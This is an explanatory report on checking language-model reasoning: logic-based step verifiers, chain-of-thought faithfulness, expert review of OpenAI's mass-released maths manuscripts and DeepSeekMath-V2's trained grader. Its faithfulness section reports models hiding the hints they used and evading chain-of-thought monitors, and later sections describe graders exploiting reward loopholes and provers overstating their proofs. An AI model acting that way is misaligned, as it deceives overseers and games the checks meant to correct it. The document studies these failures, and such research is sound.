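Passing does predict a right answer on ProofWriter. On BioASQ the improvement is about three percentage points and only about 86 chains passed, so it could easily be due to chance. A more basic problem is that the paper scores VeriCoT by whether the final answers were right, so the *Zelda* chain would count as a success if it passed. A step checker is meant to catch bad steps, but this evaluation doesn't measure how often VeriCoT accepts them.

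Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. In one ProofWriter chain, the model correctly stated that a mouse eats a tiger, then added that no other animal eats anything. The added claim was unnecessary and contradicted the text, in which a rabbit eats a dog. When given the verdict, the model dropped the claim and the chain passed.

Revision reduced the ungrounded and contradictory steps but left the rate of translation failures largely unchanged. That rate probably depends heavily on the kind of text. When Sadeddine and Suchanek ran LINC, the earlier logic system also included in Amazon's tests, it returned an error on at most 9% of steps from the two synthetic datasets. It failed on 24% to 30% of steps from FOLIO, whose sentences are more varied, and on about 45% of steps from EntailmentBank's science explanations. They used a small model, Llama 3 8B, for the translation, and a stronger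 one would presumably fail less often.

Some sentences fail because VeriCoT's logic can't express their meaning. One SARA chain included the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications" to an employer's being American, and the logic had no way to express "might". The model deleted the remark, and the chain passed. The deletion didn't affect the answer, but a lawyer would often want to keep such a caveat, and a system that rewards chains for passing will tend to remove them.

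### LogicTrack

VeriCoT checks a model's reasoning after the model has finished its answer. By then a user may already have read it, and a mistake in the second step may have carried through to the tenth. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that checks each step before the model writes the next one.

The model has to write each step in three parts: the premises it uses, any unstated background, and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into logic, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. Each step's score combines two components. The first gives full marks if the conclusion follows, partial credit if the solver can't determine whether it does, and none if the premises contradict it or the translation fails. The second is 1 if the premises are consistent, come from the given text and rely only on acceptable background knowledge,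 and 0 otherwise.

If a step scores below 0.8, or the chain's average falls below 0.5, LogicTrack discards the step and returns feedback on what went wrong, which the model uses to write a replacement. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack adds the best-scoring candidate to the chain anyway so that the model can finish, which means a completed chain may contain steps that failed the check.

Hu and colleagues tried this with seven small models on eight datasets, including ProofWriter, SARA and the SemEval syllogisms on which plausible conclusions mislead models. These are the averages without and with LogicTrack:

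| Model | Right answers | Right answers with every step verified | Steps not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% | 37.3% → 19.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% | 38.3% → 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% | 62.7% → 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6% → 52.8% | 18.4% → 29.8% | 37.9% → 24.8% |
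| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 16.3% → 35.5% | 47.4% → 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% → 75.1% | 23.8% → 41.4% | 42.1% → 26.9% |

The last column doesn't separate steps that wouldn't translate from steps that translated and failed.

Verification improved much more than accuracy, partly because LogicTrack keeps rewriting steps until they pass the solver and then counts how many pass. Accuracy sometimes fell even as more steps passed. On LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension puzzles, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, while its accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. On QASC, a set of science questions, far more of Llama's steps passed, but its accuracy fell from 85% to 75%.

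### A premise for every gap

People leave premises out of almost every argument they write. One pharmacist can tell another, "She takes drug A, so she may not take drug B," without adding that patients on drug A may not take drug B, because both know the rule. A checker that never supplied missing premises would reject nearly everything, as VeriCoT did on all three datasets when it didn't search for premises.

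Adding a premise can make any step follow, as long as the step doesn't contradict the list. The premise "if everything on the list is true, then so is this step" always works, and it is consistent with the list. A solver accepts such a premise whether the step is good or bad. In Charlie's case, "anyone born in 2005 is at most 15 in 2023" is false, but it doesn't contradict the statement that he is at most 18, so adding it would let the wrong step pass.

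Something similar happens in one of VeriCoT's published examples, which asks whether a section of tax law applies to Alice, who paid Bob for farm work. The text provided says only that the section applies to agricultural labour, but one reasoning step was that it covers *all* agricultural labour. To support this step, VeriCoT added a premise, labelled common sense, that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. The premise restates the claim it is meant to support, yet the step passed, even though common sense is a poor guide to whether a tax statute has exceptions.

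Sadeddine and Suchanek found the same problem in VANESSA, a checker they built. It leaves simple sentences in ordinary language, uses a language model to identify which of them imply others, and then applies fixed rules of deduction. It accepted this argument: all professional tennis players are athletes, Djokovic is an athlete, and so Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The argument has the same flaw as the one about the pope and the Vatican. VANESSA accepted it because the language model had classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as implying "Djokovic is a professional tennis player", presumably because of background knowledge that he is one.

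In its strictest mode, VANESSA does without such help and treats one sentence as implying another only if the two are identical. On Llama 3's FOLIO chains, 97% of the steps it accepted in this mode were valid, but it accepted only 26% of the valid steps. When Llama 3 judged the implications, VANESSA accepted 64% of the valid steps, but only 81% of the steps it accepted were valid.

### What guards against convenient premises

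As its first safeguard, VeriCoT discards premises that contradict the list. This stops very little, as the example of Charlie's age shows, and it can miss real conflicts. One BioASQ chain is about whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. In the chain, therapeutic macromolecules heavier than 1,000 daltons passed through pores that admit nothing above that weight, so VeriCoT found a contradiction. The model then rewrote the argument around one kind of hemichannel, Cx43, and the new version passed.

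But the formulas printed with the new version contain the same conflict. In them, Cx43 channels are hemichannels, nothing above 1,000 daltons gets through a hemichannel, all macromolecules are above 1,000 daltons, and all macromolecules get through Cx43 channels. These can be true together only if there are no Cx43 channels or no macromolecules. The solver found no contradiction because the formulas don't include the premise that both exist.

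The second safeguard is a judge, another call to a language model. It checks premises taken from the document against the text and decides whether commonsense premises are acceptable in context. The judge approved 87% to 96% of the document premises, depending on the dataset. Its approval of commonsense premises ranged from 84% on SARA, which covers tax law, to 93% on BioASQ, so it found about one in six of the commonsense premises on SARA unacceptable. The judge will also miss some unacceptable premises if it has the same blind spots as the model that proposed them.

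LogicTrack tries to prevent the problem earlier. Its instructions allow the reasoning model to use the background part of a step only for links between words, such as synonyms and definitions, and never to fill a logical gap or take premises from the statement it is trying to prove. These rules are sensible, but the model may not follow them. One of the prompts that enforce them tells the judge to be lenient and flag only direct and unambiguous conflicts with the given text, so the judge may miss a convenient new premise that doesn't contradict the text.

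The best protection may be that VeriCoT prints each premise with its source. A reader could easily miss the gap in the argument about farm work, but would be more likely to question a printed premise, marked "commonsense", that the section covers everyone who does such work. Printing premises helps most when the recovered premise is more general than the step it supports. Both "If she takes drug A, she may not take drug B" and "Nobody on drug A may take drug B" repair the pharmacist's argument, but the first adds no new information, while the second is a general rule that a colleague can look up.

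### One early error and the steps after it

A wrong step makes it harder to judge every step that depends on it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from school algebra. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. If x is the numerator, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. The faulty chain miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, then writes 5x = 9x − 20 where its own equation gives 5x = 9x − 21, and concludes that x = 5.

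The last step follows from the line before it, but nothing in the problem supports x = 5. A grader that reads the whole chain can reasonably approve the step for the first reason or reject it for the second. Graders also tend to assume earlier lines are correct, so they often approve the step without noticing the difference. Solver-based systems can have a similar problem. As written, VeriCoT's algorithm adds an ungrounded step to the list and continues, so later steps can pass by relying on it, though the chain as a whole still fails.

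In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) keep the steps in ordinary language but separate the two questions. Their method, PARC, first has a model identify which earlier steps each step relies on. A model then judges each step given only those premises. Finally, an ordinary program follows the links and marks any step that is correct in itself but relies on a wrong one as an "accumulation error".

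On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B detected only 12% of accumulation errors when given the whole chain, but 58% with PARC. Its detection of ordinary errors rose from 61% to 75%. False alarms also increased, as the share of correct steps that the model marked as correct fell from 97% to 89%. These figures come from chains with wrong final answers. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the labels. The researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with five of its error labels.

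PARC also depends on linking each step to the right premises. If it misses a premise, it may mark a good step as wrong or fail to carry an error forward to the steps that depend on it. The larger models found more than 90% of the premises on GSM8K, and PARC worked about as well with their links as with the reference links.

### Judging from verified premises only

ARES, a method from You and colleagues, goes further by letting a step count as a premise for later steps only if it has passed the check. In one of their examples, a chain applies rules such as "from H3, derive AZ". Step 7 uses a rule that doesn't exist to get from AZ to SG. Step 8 uses a real rule to get from SG to C6. A model that saw all the previous steps gave step 8 the top score of 1, since C6 does follow from SG. ARES gave it 0, because step 7 had failed and so SG could not be used as a premise.

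Many steps in ordinary language are neither certain nor hopeless, so ARES works with probabilities. A language model estimates how likely it is that the available premises support a step, and ARES keeps the step as a premise with that probability. It repeats the whole process many times and averages the results. Suppose step 1 has a probability of 0.8, and step 2 certainly follows from step 1 but has no support without it. Step 1 will be available in about 80% of the runs, so the score for step 2 is

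0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

With enough runs, the average is very likely to be close to the exact value. To bring the scores of all m steps within ε of their exact values with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is 265. This is the "guarantee" in the paper's title, and it covers only the error from sampling. If the language model wrongly believes that step 1 supports step 2, more runs will give a more precise estimate of a wrong number. The paper accepts that ARES can help only a model that already judges single inferences well.

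Using GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 0.90 on artificial chains built to contain inherited errors, while the same model reading the whole chain scored 0.63. The score combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its reports that are right. On chains of 50 steps, ARES still scored about 0.89 or above, while the other methods had dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4.

ARES loses most of its advantage on more natural chains. The paper claims the best result on PRMBench, a set of maths solutions, but in its table the whole-chain grader scores slightly higher, at 0.643 against 0.640 for ARES. On DeltaBench, ARES scored 0.708 and a simpler method that used all the previous steps scored 0.699. The researchers explain that errors spread less in these datasets and that annotators didn't always mark the ones that did spread. ARES is probably most useful for long chains in which each step depends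 closely on the one before.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

All these methods judge a chain of thought as an argument, regardless of who wrote it. Whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the model's answer is a separate question, called trace faithfulness. In a small example of unfaithfulness from Anthropic's study of addition, the model described carrying the 1 but had computed the sum another way.

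Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer, without looking inside the model. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a hint let them earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

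Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without hints. They asked questions such as whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Such contradictions were already rare in the best models of early 2025, even though Chen and colleagues found that one of the same models did not mention most hints.

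A chain of thought is likely to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach its answer. A model can adopt a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it usually can't do a long calculation that way. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) changed the hints they gave models so that using them took several steps of reasoning. The models then revealed the hints in their written reasoning far more often.

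The step-checking experiments offer some indirect evidence that a model's answers can be partly independent of the reasoning it writes. Qwen2.5 7B, asked for step-by-step reasoning on QASC, wrote no steps and still got 88% of the answers right, so it evidently didn't need written steps for those questions. Training can also change either the reasoning or the answers with little change in the other. When Feng and colleagues trained the same model to prefer chains that pass VeriCoT, its pass rate on BioASQ rose from 22.9% to 26.8%, while its accuracy went from 79.7% to 79.4%. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on LogicTrack's corrections, its average accuracy rose from 55% to 68%, but about 43% of its steps still failed verification, compared with 42% before. Neither training result proves that the chains were unfaithful.

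VeriCoT's revisions widen this gap. The model has already given an answer when it learns that its argument failed, and it then writes a new argument that will pass the check. The new argument may well be better, but it can't be a record of how the model first reached the answer. In LogicTrack, the model writes its answer after the checked steps, so those steps can at least influence the answer.

As with the pharmacist's patient, if the argument for Charlie is sound, a benefits officer can pay him regardless of what went on inside the model. But what went on inside the model matters for the next applicant. If the model approved Charlie because it applied the age limit, it will probably reject a 22-year-old. If it said yes because that is the answer to most questions of this kind, it may approve the 22-year-old too, and the officer could not have predicted this from the valid argument it wrote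 for Charlie.

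## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: proofs reviewed by experts

VeriCoT and LogicTrack can test only steps that can be translated into logic, and most research mathematics is much harder to translate than a question about child benefits. Mathematicians usually check it by reading it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed progress on 372 open problems. Fewer than half had Lean proofs. Confidence in the others depends on how well experts can spot mistakes and how many of the manuscripts they read.

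### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a principal result, its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the problems fully and special cases of another 27%.

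OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of those without Lean proofs might contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae, which cites OpenAI's repository. This percentage seems to be a share of the 722 manuscripts, with one main result in each, because Information Age (2026) gives the number of formalised main results as 300. If it were a share of the 372 problem families, the number would be only 156. About 420 manuscripts would therefore lack a Lean proof of their main result. The percentage doesn't show how many of the 372 families have a formalised solution, because one family may contain several formalised manuscripts and another none.

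On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed yet that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this should be easy for some results. One 199-page manuscript proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, six weeks later, implies the same result. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, this still leaves open whether the 199-page argument is correct.

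### A sign error and its consequences

The first corrections came within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, the number in the title of Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). According to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and updating one citation.

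Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts without saying that they worked for OpenAI. If an internal audit found it, OpenAI was still checking the manuscripts after publishing them. That would fit a company representative's statement, also reported by Fakti.bg, that about half of the results were published without full verification.

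A made-up example shows how one wrong sign can affect several papers. Suppose a paper claims that if three numbers a, b and c add up to zero, then a³ + b³ + c³ = −3abc. Its proof starts from the identity

(a + b)³ = a³ + b³ + 3ab(a + b).

Since a + b = −c, the left side is −c³ and the last term is −3abc, so the sum of the cubes should be 3abc. The author wrote the last term as +3abc and got the opposite sign. This is easy to correct, and a later paper can still use the result if it only needs the sum to be a multiple of 3 when a, b and c are whole numbers. But if another paper needs the sum to be negative whenever abc is positive, correcting the sign won't repair that paper's argument.

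### How a mathematician reads a proof

A referee reading a long proof usually looks for the main idea before checking details. If a problem has been open for decades, the obvious approaches have failed, and the proof must do something they did not. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims to settle whether an algorithm could decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem means that no such algorithm exists for whole numbers. The natural way to extend this result to fractions is to find an equation that picks out the whole numbers among them. An algorithm for fractions would then yield one for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody has found such an equation, and the manuscript does not need one, as Leech and colleagues explain, so a referee would want to know what it uses instead.

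The referee can use the answer to decide which steps to examine most closely. This 62-page proof probably contains many routine calculations, and an error in one of them can often be repaired, but an error in the step that gets past the old obstacle probably can't be. After Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to fix.

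Testing special cases is a quick way to catch errors. For the claim about cubes, a reader might try a = 1, b = 1 and c = −2. The cubes add up to −6, while −3abc is 6, so the claim is false. But a reader who tried 1, −1 and 0 would get zero on both sides and miss the error. A wrong term is most likely to vanish in the simple cases that are easiest to calculate.

Finally, referees don't normally re-prove a published theorem that a paper cites, but they do check that the paper meets the theorem's conditions. This works well when many people have already read and used the theorem. But the manuscript on fractions depends on two other new manuscripts from the same release, and Leech and colleagues describe both as unconfirmed. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about 86%.

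### When the writing is no guide

Readers also judge a proof by how well its author writes. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. A clear account of the main difficulty used to be fairly good evidence that the author understood it, so a referee short of time might read the routine parts less closely. A model can write such an account even when the proof doesn't work.

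Bad writing is no longer a reliable sign of bad mathematics either. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American, according to Infobae, that some of the texts were AI slop and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Dismissing unreadable proofs is a reasonable way to save time when the author is human, but a model can get the mathematics right and explain it badly. In the October round of First Proof, an experiment in which mathematicians grade AI-written proofs, the best system solved nine of ten problems, yet about a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition.

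### First Proof

First Proof provides some of the best evidence on how AI-written proofs fare when experts read all of them. Eleven mathematicians started it in February 2026 with ten problems from their own research, which they had solved but not published, so no model could have learned the solutions in training. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems that the organisers tried, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. These were for problems 9 and 10, and one was nearly identical to an existing proof, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών*.

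OpenAI made its own attempt with an internal model and asked experts for feedback. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named six answers as probably correct. Another company list had the same answers except the one to problem 2. The Sociable reports both lists and puts the longer one later, but adds that mathematicians had already found possible holes in at least one of the six. Whichever list came first, the company changed its view of the problem 2 answer within days, despite expert help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

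The organisers made the later rounds stricter. They ran every system themselves, removed the systems' names from the answers and gathered about 30 mathematicians to grade them.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems tested | Several public models | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems | GPT-6 Astra and four others |
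| Time allowed | No common limit for public entries beyond the one-week challenge | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Best result in the organisers' tests | 2 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In June, at least two experts judged each answer. Spider's Web's *Algorytmy wyłożyły się na zadaniach od matematyków* (2026) reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one answer was essentially correct or needed only minor corrections. One of these answers used a different approach from the human proof. Other answers looked very professional but avoided the step on which the proof depended. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score as "six or seven", perhaps because reviewers can reasonably disagree about how large a gap a correct proof may have.

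In October the referees scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. The organisers also introduced negative scores, so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several companies' models, solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Every answer from the one system built on an openly available model contained major errors. Only four of Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, which also affects checks of correctness, because a referee can't confirm a borrowed result without knowing its source.

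These scores can't be applied directly to the 722 manuscripts. A different model wrote the manuscripts, and OpenAI published only a selection of its results. The referees' task was also easier in First Proof because each problem had a human proof of at most 12 pages, which showed them where the difficulty lay. Referees have no such proof to consult when the problem was open.

OpenAI's selection could let in wrong proofs. The model attempted about 3,600 problems that don't appear in the release. If it failed on roughly that many, and 1% of its failed attempts looked convincing enough to be selected, the release would contain about 36 wrong results, or a tenth of the 372. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why Andrew Sutherland, who kept the record of checks on the Riemann proof, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Infobae quotes him as saying that this is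 how open science works.

### What a spot check can establish

Thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found many more by now. This is some evidence, but its strength depends on how many manuscripts people have read carefully, and Thezvi was writing only days after the release.

A random sample would be more informative. Suppose referees chose 60 of the roughly 420 unformalised manuscripts at random, read them thoroughly and found no errors. If a share p of the manuscripts were wrong, the chance of this happening would be about

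(1 − p)^60.

For p = 5%, the chance of a clean sample is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An error rate much above 5% would therefore make the clean sample quite surprising, but a rate of 4% or 5% could easily have gone undetected. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: if a random sample of n items contains no errors, the error rate is probably below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the usual standard of 95% confidence, because the chance of a clean sample is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

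After a clean sample of 60, about 18 of the 360 unread manuscripts could still be wrong. The referees would have to read more than half of the 420 to bring the limit down to 1%, and all but about 20 to be 95% confident that none were wrong.

This assumes that the referees never miss an error. If they caught only two-thirds of the wrong manuscripts, a clean sample of 60 would put the limit at about 7.5% instead of 5%. They would be especially likely to miss an inherited error. A referee reading one of the two dependent manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew might have found nothing wrong with it if they took the construction from the other paper as given.

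The sample also has to be random, but mathematicians read what interests them. The famous results will get far more attention than an obscure manuscript without a Lean proof, so a lack of errors in the first group is weak evidence about the second. The corrections so far don't establish the error rate either. Three withdrawals out of about 420 is 0.7%, but that is only a minimum, because there is no public count of the manuscripts checked by the people who found the error.

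Even 60 thorough readings would be a lot of work. In October's First Proof, 30 referees met for two days to grade at most 50 answers, which is more than one day of referee time per short proof. At that rate, 420 proofs would take about 500 days of expert work, and many of OpenAI's manuscripts are probably much longer than the First Proof answers.

### Whether to publish before checking

Prompt release has support from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study, which OpenAI consulted and whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computation used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI says it wants to enable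 further progress in mathematics. A mathematician who has spent years on one of these problems would presumably want to know about a possible solution now, even if it has a gap. OpenAI also promises to keep earlier versions of manuscripts public when it corrects them, and to withdraw those it can't fix.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, given how sceptical mathematicians are about AI. The company had done something similar two months earlier. On 1 August it published ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

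Lee takes the early withdrawals as a sign that OpenAI vetted the manuscripts too little, and asks who should have to make sense of arguments that initially read as AI slop. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It later also protested against the Riemann proof.

An earlier episode supports the critics. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the correction from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems. He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Lean couldn't have caught this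 mistake, since the proofs may have been correct, and it took someone who knew the subject to notice it.

Townsend's proposal seems to keep most of the benefits of releasing the results quickly. OpenAI could have announced the 300 formalised results and, at the same time, posted the others as unverified drafts, which specialists could still have used. It did disclose which results had Lean proofs, so the proposal would mainly have changed how the results were presented. But presentation matters when the main constraint is the number of willing referees. Fuller disclosure would also have helped referees, since only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them, according to Leech and colleagues.

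### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof alone does not make mathematicians certain of a theorem. The author first shows the proof to colleagues, who look for gaps. If they find none, referees read it, and then other mathematicians simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process is likely to expose an error, because a false theorem eventually conflicts with other results. Mathematicians become more confident in a theorem as they use it, so they never become very confident in one that nobody cares about.

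They were criticizing formal verification, then a popular hope for proving computer programs correct. They expected such proofs to be extremely long and dull. Nobody would discuss them over coffee or try to improve them, so the process that makes ordinary theorems trustworthy would never begin.

Lean addresses part of this problem. Its kernel can check a proof whether or not anyone finds it interesting, and it checked all 17 million lines of Alpöge's. Human reviewers sometimes miss errors. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Live Science that some famous papers are wrong because of small problems with their wording.

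But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also pointed out that no formal proof can show that its statement captures the informal idea behind it, and Lean doesn't solve this problem. Mathematicians still have to judge that themselves, decide whether the result is new, and learn to use its ideas elsewhere.

The unformalised manuscripts need the whole process, which depends on readers other than the author. Four manuscripts in the release cite the one on the zeta function, but the same model wrote all five, so the citations are weak evidence that anybody has tested the argument. Kevin Buzzard told New Scientist that he had looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

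## DeepSeekMath-V2: proofs graded by a model

Mathematicians could not read all of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts within a few weeks, and a model that is learning to write proofs produces many times as many. Developers therefore train other models to grade them. One of the fullest public accounts of this approach comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in November 2025 released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that both writes and grades proofs.

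### Why right answers are not enough

Developers trained earlier reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The score is called the reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit this method with raising models' results on some contests from poor to nearly perfect within a year.

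But a final-answer reward gives full marks to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, as in the *Legend of Zelda* puzzle. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16. Training on enough varied problems will therefore probably remove this habit. A gap in an argument is harder to train away, because it may never change the answer. And a problem that begins "Prove that" often has no final answer to check.

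Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs. The models were also poor graders, and often called a proof valid when it contained an obvious flaw.

### Training the grader

DeepSeek's grader, which the company calls a verifier, reads a problem and a written proof, lists any faults and gives one of three scores:

- **1** for a complete proof with every step justified.
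- **0.5** for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details.
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

A proof can't get the full score of 1 if it cites a published result without proving it. This rule is reasonable for a school competition, but almost no research paper would get full marks under it.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score s and the grader gave it s′, the grader earned

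1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its review followed the required format. This reward has a loophole. A grader that gives a bad proof the correct score of 0 earns full marks even if it invented the fault.

To close the loophole, the researchers trained a second model, the "meta-verifier", to check whether the faults listed by the original grader exist and justify its score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its review. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the grader was trained to increase the meta-verifier's ratings, so ratings from mathematicians would have been better evidence that the reviews improved.

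*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a cruder version of the same problem. Graders rewarded only for their verdicts began to repeat phrases and interrupt themselves, though they still sometimes reached the right verdict. A second model checks whether each review reads normally, but does not check its mathematics.

Checking the listed faults helps prevent false alarms but does much less to prevent false acceptances, because a review that lists no faults gives the second grader nothing to check.

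### A reward for admitting mistakes

When the researchers asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives itself, and m is the second grader's rating of the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If m is 1, the rewards are:

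| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a prover can't solve a problem, its best option is to report that, but it does even better if it can find and fix its mistakes before answering.

However, the formula rewards honest self-assessment only as far as the grader is accurate, because it compares the prover's assessment with the grader's score, not with the truth. If the grader misses a fatal flaw, a prover that rates its proof as perfect can earn 1.00, while one that identifies the flaw and scores itself 0 earns 0.76.

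### What DeepSeekMath-V2 solved

For the hardest problems, the model starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs using the reviews, favoring reviews that report faults. It stops when one proof passes all 64 gradings, or after 16 rounds.

Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

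These marks are good evidence that a model can learn from another model's grades how to write proofs. Shao and colleagues say that when the model didn't fully solve a problem, it "typically" identified the real faults in its proof. They don't report how often it confidently presented a wrong proof, and 24 problems would be too few to measure a low rate.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 did better than both on 91 school-level problems, but DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs, and DeepSeek had trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to satisfy a version of that grader.

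### How graders compare with experts

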